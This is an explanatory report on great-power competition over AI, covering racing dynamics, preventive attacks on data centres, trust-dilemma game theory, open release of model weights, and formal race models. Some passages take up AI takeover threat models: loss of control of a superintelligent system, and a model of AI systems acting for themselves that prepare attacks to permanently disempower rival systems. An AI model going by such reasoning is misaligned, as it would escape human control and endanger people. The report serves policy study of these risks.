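# International cooperation to keep AI development stable: shared software, level playing fields and the role of the OECD

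## Why might competition over AI make relations between states unstable?

Governments treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of wealth and military power, and some, above all the United States and China, compete to lead in it. In 2017 Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, said that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and in the same year China set a goal of leading the field by 2030. *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, recorded both statements and warned that talk of an "AI arms race" rests on a mistaken view of the risks and adds new ones. Such talk continued, and in July 2025 the US government put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI action plan.

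People who worry about competition over AI mostly fear that states trying to take the lead may neglect safety, arm in a hurry, or attack a rival's laboratories before the rival finishes its work. Cooperation between states is one proposed remedy. Many of the arguments for it concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system at least as capable as the most competent people at every kind of thinking, or superintelligence, which means a system far more capable than those people. Much of the case for cooperation depends on whether such a system would give one state lasting power over the rest.

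### Racing, winning and stability

A racing dynamic arises when competitors accept more risk than they would choose alone, because they may lose the lead if they delay. Miles Brundage describes some evidence of this among companies in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a set of essays for the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania that disagree about where the danger lies. Three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had each written into their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did so. Outside testers were getting days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for months. These examples concern firms rather than states, and Brundage grants that more practised testing explains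 part of the speed-up.

A contest is winner-takes-all if the first to succeed gains most of the benefit or power and later arrivals gain little. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the winner-takes-all condition to distinguish a race from ordinary competition. Competition over gross domestic product is not a race in this sense, because no amount of it ends the contest.

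Strategic stability means that no state has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis or to build up arms quickly in calmer times. Between nuclear powers, the first condition, called crisis stability, depends on the ability to retaliate, because a state that can absorb an attack and still destroy the attacker's cities has no need to strike first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites a 1990 joint statement in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to favour weapons that could survive a first strike.

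A new technology can upset the balance of arms even when states can still retaliate against an attack. James Fearon, a contributor to the RAND essays, gives the example of Russia, which developed a nuclear-powered torpedo apparently in part because American missile defences, and American withdrawal from the treaty that had limited them, made it doubt that its missiles would get through. Russia could still retaliate, but it had added another weapon to do so. An AI system that could track submarines or disable command networks would strain both the balance of arms and the ability to retaliate.

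### From a rival's lead to an attack

Katzke and Futerman start from the premises of the people who want to race. Suppose that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, that governments know this, and that they put survival first. On those premises, the authors argue, racing defeats itself, because it endangers even the state most likely to win. Their argument about war goes like this:

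1. State A approaches superintelligence while state B lags behind.
2. B relies on the threat of nuclear retaliation to keep A from attacking or coercing it, and expects A's new system to undo that threat.
3. B therefore regards the finished system as a danger to its existence. Once the system works, B's threats will carry no weight, so B has to act earlier.
4. An all-out war would ruin B as well. But A also wants to avoid a nuclear exchange, so B may judge that a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, by cyber operation or conventional missile, would stay limited.
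5. If B prefers that gamble to permanent inferiority, it attacks.

Better security does not solve A's problem, because it stops B's spies from copying the work and erasing A's lead but leaves B with force as its only option. Katzke and Futerman see three ways in which A might escape attack. B might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then A had no reason to race. A might hide the project, which is hard when it needs enormous data centres. Or B might leave A alone because it thinks it has a good enough chance of winning, but that requires a race so close that neither side has time to spare for safety.

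Besides war, the other two dangers are loss of control and concentration of power. A state could gain a decisive advantage only if progress were very fast, since slow progress would let others keep up, and developers are most likely to lose control of what they have built when progress is very fast. A system able to defeat every army would then threaten its maker too. If the developers do keep control, a handful of officials or executives would hold the same overwhelming power over their own country, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a democracy must win the race to protect democracy.

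Karl Mueller, another of the RAND contributors, notes that an attack would happen only if the competition gave leaders a motive to use force and deterrence then failed. He calls such an attack preventive, meaning that a state uses force now to weaken an adversary before a conflict that may come later. The targets could be laboratories, chip plants, power supplies, the models themselves or the people who build them, and the means range from quiet sabotage and assassination to missile strikes. The leading state may also be tempted to attack. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, considers wars to secure the advantages of AGI as well as wars to deny them to a rival. But Mueller thinks China might be content to follow closely, steal what it can and put the technology to use faster than its inventors, in which case bombing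 American data centres would cut off its own supply.

There is little direct evidence, because nobody has fought such a war. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which the states that were falling behind regularly went to war. Players in a game risk nothing, so this shows little more than that the reasoning comes naturally to people.

Uncertainty makes all of this worse, because a state can have reason to attack even when it doesn't believe its rival is about to win. Suppose it considers domination five times as bad as the consequences of a limited attack, and expects the attack to work. By this calculation alone, it has reason to strike once it puts the chance of domination above one in five, and a government with poor information can easily raise its estimate from one in twenty to one in four. Satellites can count missile silos, but much of what matters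 in AI is in private code and data. Sarah Kreps, who wrote the opening essay of the RAND collection, compares the present with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's forces and went through repeated crises. She concludes that a fast approach to AGI, with progress that rivals can observe, would be safer than a slow one that is hard to observe. Brundage draws the opposite lesson about speed, because the Cold War balance took years of diplomacy to settle, while the standing of AI developers can change within weeks.

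Kreps's argument depends more on whether states can see each other's AI work than on how fast that work advances. She admits that this visibility is hard to achieve, because a state that opens up while its rival stays secret may put itself at a disadvantage. A state that expects an attack also has good reason to hide its work, which leaves its rival with even less information.

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any such project. In the essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher doubts that the threat is credible. The researcher argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, that intelligence about the other side's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify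 starting a war, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. These are good reasons to doubt that a state would launch a deliberate campaign of sabotage, but they are less reassuring about attacks made by mistake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government that wrongly believes its rival is training the most advanced system yet in a particular data centre, and considers firing missiles at the centre.

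### When restraint pays

Katzke and Futerman use an example to show why a government might race to build AI despite the danger, even if it only modestly distrusts its rival and has no wish to dominate anyone. In their example, the United States thinks its own project has a 10 per cent chance of escaping control and destroying everyone. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build the system, with a result just as bad from the American point of view. A government that cares only about survival would race, because 10 per cent is the smaller risk.

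This situation is known as a trust dilemma in game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. Each side prefers mutual restraint to racing, but races if it expects the other to. For two states, A and B, the numbers show how good each outcome is for A. B's numbers are the same with the roles reversed.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4 | 0 |
| A races | 3 | 2 |

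Suppose A thinks B will restrain itself with probability *p*. Restraint is then worth 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3. The same holds for B, so each has reason to restrain itself only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do so. If both put the probability at 60 per cent, racing looks slightly better (2.6 against 2.4), so both race and get 2, although each would have preferred the outcome worth 4.

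If the 3 and the 4 are exchanged, racing alone becomes the best outcome and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Restraint then has an expected payoff of 3*p*, and racing has one of 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*, which is larger for every possible *p*. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so even perfect trust would not help. An agreement would have to change the payoffs, for instance by punishing whoever breaks it. In a trust dilemma, raising each side's confidence in the other can be enough, which is why inspection matters so much to people who favour that model.

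The case for restraint therefore depends on whether a government would rather win alone or see both sides hold back. Katzke and Futerman think the three dangers make holding back the better outcome. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach that conclusion in stages, starting from the prisoner's dilemma just described, which is how they present the view of those who want to race. They lower the value of mutual racing because of the risks, and the value of winning alone because a win may not bring domination. Winning alone and mutual restraint are then worth the same, so restraint is only as good as racing, and only for a state that is certain its rival will hold back too. Adding the benefits of cooperation to the value of mutual restraint produces a trust dilemma. A leader who places little value on those benefits, or who is sure of controlling whatever his scientists build, can understand this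 argument and still want to race.

The two-thirds threshold also depends on the payoffs chosen. If *M* is the payoff from mutual restraint, *L* from racing alone, *R* from mutual racing and *S* from restraining alone, the threshold is (*R* − *S*) / [(*M* − *L*) + (*R* − *S*)], as long as *M* exceeds *L* and *R* exceeds *S*. Raising *M* from 4 to 6 lowers it to two fifths. Katzke and Futerman use different payoffs. If their table is arranged as the trust dilemma they describe, these are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraining alone, and a one-in-nine chance that the other side shows restraint is enough. This is why they claim that checks on an agreement could be far from perfect.

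But belief in a decisive advantage also makes it worse to be the one left behind. If *S* falls from 0 to −2 in the table above, the threshold rises to four fifths. The assumption that makes racing so dangerous therefore has opposing effects on how much trust is required. Because nobody knows the true numbers, the table is useful for showing which beliefs matter, but a government can't use it to work out how much trust is enough.

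### What if AI has no single winner?

The main objection to this argument is that AI may spread gradually through economies, as electricity did, and never produce a winner. In *Beyond the Space Race*, Max Scott, a former American diplomat, contrasts AI with the race to the Moon, which had a finish. He observes that AI development is continuous and that researchers do not agree on what AGI is. Katzke and Futerman concede that if military gains came gradually, other states could keep rough parity and no state would gain a decisive advantage.

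Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that advocates of racing seem to assume that, at some level of AI capability, being one level ahead is enough to dominate everyone else. Dominance may instead require a lead of many levels, say level 30 against level 15, which is hard to keep. Each further advance may take more resources than the last, and rivals can train their own models on a leader's outputs, steal the weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) or sabotage the leader. The usual answer is that AI may soon improve AI so quickly that a small lead becomes a huge one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such fast progress makes it more likely that no human group stays in control, in which case no state holds the advantage. This is a fair argument against racing to win, but the prospect of humans losing control is not reassuring.

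Fearon disputes the assumption on military grounds. To cancel nuclear deterrence, a state would need either a first strike that destroys all of its enemy's weapons or a nearly perfect defence, and it could not realistically test either beforehand. The enemy could meanwhile add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or smuggle bombs in by sea. Economic growth would not cancel deterrence either, since South Korea and the United States are far richer than North Korea and still cannot safely invade it. If he is right, step 2 of the argument for war is false, but steps 3 to 5 require only that B believes step 2. Mueller argues that leaders' expectations matter more here than the facts, and Fearon accepts that states' fear of each other in a crisis could push them towards a first strike.

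If AI does spread gradually, and governments know it, B faces no deadline and has little reason to attack. A state that holds back while the other races also loses less; with *S* at 1 in the table, the threshold drops to one half. But restraint may also gain less, and if its only effect is slower growth, few governments will want it. A pact to stop short of some dangerous level would have no obvious place to set the limit, and it would be hard to enforce because, as Katzke and Futerman admit, civilian and military uses of ordinary AI are nearly impossible to tell apart.

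If the contest never ends, the case for cooperation would rest less on fear of war and more on shared risks. Companies and states can still cut corners, and a model that helps an amateur make a pathogen endangers every country, whoever built it. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding accumulating risks of this kind to a game-theoretic model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Common safety standards would still be useful, and so would help for countries that lag behind, though more for fairness and trade than for survival. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to put avoiding disaster ahead of winning, whatever course the technology takes.

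### What can be open, and how states can cooperate

Many proposals for cooperation begin with openness, which can mean several things. A developer can publish its code, the instructions for training or running a model. It can publish the model's weights, which anyone with enough hardware can then run and alter, often without the training data or code. It can release the data, so that outsiders can see what the model learned from, or the research, from which any competent team can learn to do something similar. It can share its safety methods, such as tests for dangerous behaviour, without releasing the model. It can also disclose what it aims to build, on what scale and by when. "Open release" ordinarily refers to code, methods or trained models.

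Publishing code and weights affects stability by narrowing the gap between leader and follower, and it cannot be undone. Openness about aims reduces guesswork without changing that gap. Kreps wants roughly this second kind of openness, in which other governments can see test results and the scale of computing but the models stay private.

States can cooperate in three broad ways. They can share technology, through open release or joint research. They can even out the conditions under which they compete, such as access to chips, skills or the terms of trade. They can also agree on rules, from voluntary principles to binding treaties, in bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. In the table's terms, agreed rules are supposed to raise *p*, the confidence that the other side will hold back. Shared technology and more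 even conditions mainly affect *S*, because a country that can catch up loses less by waiting.

They also narrow the gap between competitors. A rival that still hopes to win may have less reason to bomb the leader's data centres, but Katzke and Futerman expect that nobody in such a close race will have time for safety.

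## Would open release stop one country or company from taking everything?

The best-known argument for sharing AI with everyone dates from December 2015, when OpenAI was founded as a non-profit laboratory. OpenAI (2015) announced that its backers had committed $1 billion, that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and that it would share any patents with the world. Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) quotes a 2015 interview in which Elon Musk, who co-chaired the laboratory with Sam Altman, said the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", since no person or small group would then have a superpower that the others lacked.

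The argument for open release is that a group can dominate with AI only if it has something its rivals lack. Anyone can copy software at almost no cost, so once a laboratory publishes its code and methods, its rivals have them too. Anyone who then tries to coerce the others will face opponents with comparable systems. This argument holds only if software is what separates the leader from its rivals, and if people with comparable systems can stop one another.

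OpenAI's announcement originally said it wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), on the Future of Life Institute's website, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both have this wording, but OpenAI's own website now ends the phrase at "possible". Recruitment was also a motive. Three days before the launch, in a message collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. Researchers prefer employers who let them publish, as Bostrom observes, so a laboratory can have good reason to be open even if it doesn't care who ends up with AI.

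### Speed, and the gap between competitors

Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used "openness" mostly to mean publishing code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as possible. He judged it by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to design advanced AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people or institutions that hold such AI to use it for the common good. Musk's argument is about the political problem, while most of Bostrom's worries are about the control problem.

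Openness may speed up AI development, because published code lets more people use existing techniques and saves researchers from repeating each other's work. Forcing companies to publish could slow it, since a company that can't profit from its ideas has less reason to fund them. But Bostrom thought a laboratory that chose to be open would probably speed up the field. Faster progress brings the benefits sooner but leaves less time to solve the control problem. Safety research may also fall behind other AI research, because researchers are likely to publish most of it anyway, so it gains less from further openness. Bostrom gave all this little weight because he didn't expect a modest increase in openness to change the pace much.

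He was more worried about the gap between competitors. If all developers have the same algorithms, or even the same source code, they will differ mainly in compute and data, so more of them will be close to the front. This affects safety in two ways.

A leader in a close race can't pause without giving up its lead. Suppose that part of the control mechanism can be built only after the rest of the system works, and that this takes six months. A developer with a two-year lead could take the six months and stay ahead, but one with a one-month lead would be overtaken by somebody less careful. Restraint also becomes less likely as the number of rivals grows. If each rival would independently hold back with a probability of 90 per cent, the chance that all of them do is 81 per cent with two rivals and about 35 per cent with ten.

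A leader in a close race also can't accept a system that is safer but slower. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer or coalition of states that is far ahead could use the slower system for a while as it looks for better controls or negotiates with the others. With a rival close behind, the leader would lose the race. Bostrom regards the loss of both options as an important harm, and this is the main reason his paper is so much less favourable to open code than OpenAI's founders were.

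### Who gains when the software is free?

Open release makes it harder for one developer to monopolise the benefits of AI, and Bostrom accepts this part of Musk's argument. But if everyone has the software, those with the most compute gain more influence over the outcome. Bostrom thinks this would bring the distribution of power after advanced AI closer to the distribution before it. Money can buy compute and governments can control it to some extent, whereas any small company might make a secret breakthrough in algorithms. People who would rather have existing governments and electorates in charge than whichever laboratory gets lucky might therefore welcome openness.

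In 2017 he described computing power as fairly widely distributed, including between countries. The more concentrated it is, the weaker the 2015 argument becomes, because a country with most of the world's advanced chips could publish all its code and still run far more copies of the resulting system than anyone else.

But openness also helps small groups. Bostrom illustrates this with a simple model in which a developer must find a certain number of key ideas, and each researcher finds them at the same average rate. Suppose a lone researcher has roughly a 10 per cent chance of finding any given idea in the time available, and a team of ten has about a 63 per cent chance. If the work is secret and takes five ideas, the team succeeds about 10 per cent of the time and the lone researcher less than once in 100,000 attempts. If others have published four of the five ideas, the team is only six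 or seven times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. So openness favours the owners of data centres if hardware is the bottleneck, but gives outsiders a chance if the bottleneck is a final insight. Bostrom does not claim to know which bottleneck will apply.

Openness also makes a singleton less likely. Bostrom uses this term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to solve major problems of global coordination. A dictator with superintelligence would be a singleton, but so would a world body in which every nation had a say. Someone can therefore fear a monopoly and still want a singleton. Bostrom's reason for wanting one is that some future technology may favour attack over defence. If anyone could cheaply engineer a microbe that wrecks the natural environment, and nobody could afford to guard against it, then in a world of many independent powers somebody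 would eventually release it by accident, as blackmail or in war.

Open release makes binding rules seriously difficult to establish. A few holders of advanced AI can negotiate with one another, but if thousands of groups hold it, any agreement has to bind all of them, including some that no government has identified. Bostrom concludes that for someone who most wants to avoid humanity's permanent ruin, the political effects of openness look negative on balance. He grants that people who care most about those alive today could reasonably judge otherwise, because they have more to gain if the benefits are widely shared.

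### Would many AI systems hold one another in check?

Musk's argument requires that people with comparable AI can stop anyone who tries to dominate. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, set out a model that makes this requirement precise, though their attackers and defenders are AI systems acting for themselves rather than states. The leading system needs some time to prepare an attack that would permanently disempower its rivals. The next system starts later, by a length of time they call the lag, and then needs time to prepare a defence. The leader ends up alone if

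attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose the leader needs 30 days to prepare an attack and its rivals need 3 to prepare a defence. If the rivals are 60 days behind the leader, their defence is ready on day 63, which is too late. If they are 15 days behind, it is ready on day 18, and more than one power survives. In this case open release works as Musk hoped, because it shortens the lag. But if an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 9, the leader wins even if open release cuts the lag to zero.

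Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect that defence may well be slower. In computer security, an attacker needs to find only one weakness that the defender has missed, and when both sides invest little, they are unlikely to find the same weaknesses. Heavy investment may favour the defender, who can eventually find and repair nearly all of the weaknesses. So open release may do little to protect a country that gets the software but can't afford to use it for defence.

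Unlike Bostrom, they think that a world with many powerful AI systems is probably safer than a world with one. If each system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values, a single dominant system has a 90 per cent chance of not sharing them. In a large population of systems, about a tenth would share them, and those systems could bargain and form coalitions with others. They admit that people might still be casualties of a long conflict between the systems.

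The comparison assumes that the systems' values vary independently. Bostrom had already pointed out that open release may undermine this assumption, because if many laboratories build on the same code, their systems may all contain the same flaw. In the extreme case, every system descends from one published model, and having many systems is the same one-in-ten gamble as having one. Many AI systems built separately may be safer than a monopoly, but open release would tend to produce near-copies.

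### Wider engagement, and the openness Bostrom favours

Openness also lets more people take part, which Bostrom considers its main benefit for safety. Developers can fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its performance, because they get more objective feedback on performance. Outsiders can correct this, and they may also care more about safety than insiders do, since everyone benefits from safety while the developer keeps most of the reward for performance. An unusually careful laboratory might do worse by letting others in, but Bostrom warns that most groups will think they are unusually careful whether or not they are.

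A promise to share could also give competitors less reason to put speed before safety, because they would expect to benefit fully from AI even if somebody else built it first. But they would have to believe the promise. A laboratory could publish freely while advanced AI is far away, when most discoveries would spread before the final stage anyway, and stop when the race becomes dangerous. That would avoid most of the harm of a close race. But as Bostrom notes, if a laboratory can reverse its policy, its rivals can't rely on the policy as a commitment to share the most valuable results. OpenAI's 2015 pledge to "strongly encourage" publication left its leaders free to change course. Code can't be recalled once it is public, but publishing it doesn't oblige a laboratory to publish the next version.

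He therefore favours some kinds of openness. He thinks sharing safety methods is clearly good, provided that it doesn't reveal too much about how to build more capable systems. He also welcomes openness about a project's values, aims and governance, because it helps projects with widely attractive aims and gives competitors grounds for trust. He is less sure about openness about capabilities. It helps society prepare, but it may intensify the race and would show a government exactly when to take over a leading project.

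In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) looked for a compromise on code as well. She thought it extremely unsafe to publish everything needed to run an AGI, since anyone with enough computing power could then run it, and impractical to publish nothing. A developer might instead release the objective function, the part of the program that defines what the system tries to achieve, and withhold the part that achieves it. Outsiders could then check the system's goal without being able to run it. This is less useful if a system's behaviour depends mostly on what it learned in training, because outsiders can then infer little about what it will do from its objective function.

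### A model of a close race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the worry about close races into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system then works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

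Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and if *e* = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose two teams each know how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by Δ. How careful the leader can be depends on when the follower would rather lose than take bigger risks to win.

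- If the follower lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the follower gets 1 − *e* when that happens. On average this is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
- To win, the follower has to make up the difference in capability by being less careful than the leader. Its own safety must be just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth *s* − Δ at most.
- The follower is content to lose as long as *s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

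The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake it, and safety can't exceed 1. It therefore chooses *s* = min(1, Δ/*e*), the formula in the original paper. Δ and *s* use the same scale, so if the lead is 0.4, the follower must give up two fifths of all possible precautions to catch up with a fully careful leader.

| Situation | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
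|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lead, bitter rivals | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Narrow lead, bitter rivals | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Narrow lead, milder rivalry | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 60% |

If three quarters of the leader's advantage comes from its software, publishing that software moves the rivals from the first row to the second. Sharing the benefits of AI, for instance by guaranteeing other countries access to its services, reduces enmity rather than the leader's advantage. In the third row, the follower gains three quarters as much from the leader's success as from its own, and the leader can be as careful with a narrow lead as with a clear one.

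The two kinds of sharing aren't entirely separate. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity, along with building trust and merging projects, and sharing software may well make a rival less hostile. But the danger in their formula depends on the ratio of the lead to enmity, so a release that cuts the lead from 0.4 to 0.1 reduces the danger only if it also cuts enmity by more than three quarters. Publishing code seems unlikely to reduce enmity that much while the winner still keeps the prize.

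Publishing the software makes the leader less careful, but the leader still wins in all three rows. If AI is a winner-takes-all contest, making the contestants more equal still leaves one winner. To prevent a monopoly, open release would have to change the contest so that those who come second can still catch up or defend themselves.

A bitter rival has no reason to object to the extra danger. At *e* = 1, the follower gets nothing from either the leader's success or a disaster, so it is indifferent between the first row and the second. A country that considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster may demand access to the technology, however much this increases the risk for everyone else.

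Open release may also bring in more competitors. Armstrong and colleagues calculate that if each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the teams are bitter rivals and everyone's capability is public, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. The risk rises because, with more teams, the best two are more likely to be close in capability.

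Their most surprising result is that more information can increase the risk. If two teams are bitter rivals with capabilities between 0 and 2, the formulas give a risk of 42 per cent when all capabilities are public and 33 per cent when each team knows only its own. When neither team knows even its own capability, the risk is zero, because neither can tell whether it needs to cut corners. At lower levels of enmity, public information can be safer than private information. In the 2016 version, Armstrong and colleagues added that the lessons hold only if the results persist in more realistic models.

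### When luck and learning enter the race

In the original model the higher score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. Two states again trade safety against performance, but the state that is behind may still make the discovery first. A parameter called decisiveness, *m*, sets how much a lead in performance matters. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 55 per cent of the time when *m* is 2 and 88 per cent when *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the results approach those of the original model.

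This makes a great difference to close races. Take two states that are exactly equal and bitterly hostile. In the original model neither takes any precautions, and disaster is certain. In the later one, suppose both have chosen safety *s* and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε*m*/4, an expected gain of *s*ε*m*/4. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of ε, an expected loss of ε/2. Gain and loss balance when *s* = 2/*m*. With *m* at 20, each state keeps a tenth of full safety and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. With *m* at 2 or less, both keep full safety even though they are level. So Bostrom's fear of close races is well founded if the outcome depends on small differences in performance, and much less so if luck plays a large part. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be more decisive when a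 technology improves on an existing one, because developers then know what leads to success.

They also revise the earlier result about information. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and must cut safety drastically to win. On average the first effect is stronger, so public information is safer than private information except in highly decisive races. This supports Kreps's wish for visibility between rivals, except in those races, which she would most want to calm. But open release makes rivals more equal and lets each of them see that they are, so they are less likely to be reassured by finding that the other side is far behind.

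A country that overestimates its rival may enter a dangerous race that no one else is running, as the Manhattan Project shows. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who said after the war that he would have done nothing to help build the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, ask directly whether it is dangerous for the laggard to catch up. In their model two states gain technical knowledge over time, partly by chance. In each period a state can wait and learn more, use a version of the technology that it understands well, or use a more powerful version that is more likely to win and also more likely to cause a disaster for both. Whether a smaller gap helps depends on the laggard's position:

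- If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to have much chance even by cutting corners, it doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. Closing the gap then raises the risk.
- If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners because it can't win otherwise, and the leader may take more risks in response. Closing the gap then lowers the risk.

They compare this to runners near the end of a race. A runner who is far behind gives up. Two runners who are level each have a fair chance of winning honestly and something to lose if officials catch them cheating. The runner most tempted to take a shortcut is a little way back, close enough to compete but unlikely to win by running the full course.

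On this account, software that helps a capable and hostile rival catch up with the leader could make both more careful, but the same software could bring a country that is less hostile or further behind into the race as a new competitor. Open release gives everyone the software at once, so a government that wanted to narrow only one of these gaps would have to choose whom to share with. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain of this sort, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one technology in return. In the model, when the rewards for leading are high, the bargain works only if the gap is medium-sized.

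*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers a little experimental support for the idea that laggards are dangerous. But an idealised race is very different from a national AI programme, and the experiment can't show how a government would behave when a real disaster was possible.

### One prize, one disaster, and safety that costs speed

All three race models assume a contest with a winner. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies instead earn profits continuously, and these rise with a company's own technology and fall with its rivals'. Each advance at the frontier adds to a danger that everyone shares, so the question is how far companies push before they stop. When the danger is high relative to the profits, each company would stop if and only if the others did. If they can't reliably see whether the others have stopped, they get into a war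 of attrition, in which each carries on in the hope that another will give up first. Publishing software doesn't solve this problem, because the companies need timely evidence that their rivals have really stopped.

The assumption of a single prize also makes leaders look more careful than they may be. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader gains nothing from winning by a wide margin, so it uses its whole advantage for precautions. A real leader might use it to win more customers, build better weapons or extend its lead. Bostrom similarly argues against narrowing the gap because a lead gives careful developers time to work on safety. That argument is much weaker if the leader would not use the time for safety, and open release would then do less harm than the table suggests.

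The treatment of disaster errs in the opposite direction. In the original model only the winner can cause one, but everyone who receives a powerful system through open release can misuse it or lose control of it, including people who never entered the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a version in which the loser affects safety, and find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's influence on safety grows relative to the winner's. This happens because safety is a public good. Each state bears the full burden of its own precautions while the others share the benefit, so each is tempted to do too little. The models also include only a single all-or-nothing disaster, so they can't show whether a limited accident would frighten governments into more caution.

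Safety may slow development less than the model assumes. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the model on the forum LessWrong, a reader suggested that developers will have to be safe in some respects if their systems are to be effective in the real world. Neither customers nor armies have much use for a system that ignores instructions. To include this in the model, suppose each unit of safety reduces performance by only a fraction, *a*, of a unit, so that a team's score is *c* − *as*. The same reasoning about the follower then gives *s* = min(1, Δ/(*ae*)). With a lead of 0.1 and bitter rivals, reducing *a* from 1 to 1/4 raises the leader's safety from 0.1 to 0.4, as much as cutting enmity to a quarter does.

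This gives Bostrom's preference for sharing safety methods a firmer basis, because precautions that are easier to take help even when rivals are close and hostile. But Stafford and colleagues give a reason to doubt his claim that such sharing is unambiguously good. When a powerful version of a technology becomes safer, a state that had been holding back may decide to use it, and the total risk can rise, an effect they call risk compensation. In their model, safety improvements reduce the total risk only once the technology is already safe enough, and that point comes sooner when enmity is high. Better safety methods are therefore more likely to help between bitter rivals, who may well be using the dangerous version already. If the competitors are less hostile, a small improvement may tempt one of them to deploy a system that none would otherwise have dared to use.

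## What has open release changed between countries so far?

The companies with the strongest AI models, nearly all American, sell access and keep the weights private, while several companies close behind them, mostly Chinese, publish theirs. DeepSeek drew worldwide attention to this with its R1 model in January 2025, and Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba have since published strong models too. This is mostly the reverse of the 2015 argument for open release, in which a leading laboratory would give its work to everyone else. There is now some evidence of what happens when followers publish their models, but still very little about what would happen if a leader did.

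### How far behind are open models?

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which no model was significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

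This way of counting favours open models. Epoch re-estimated the scores many times from resampled data, and treated an open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the re-estimates. If the open model had to have the higher score outright, the lag would be six months. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, for example, scored about 152 in April 2026, slightly less than Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older. The average gap in scores was 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

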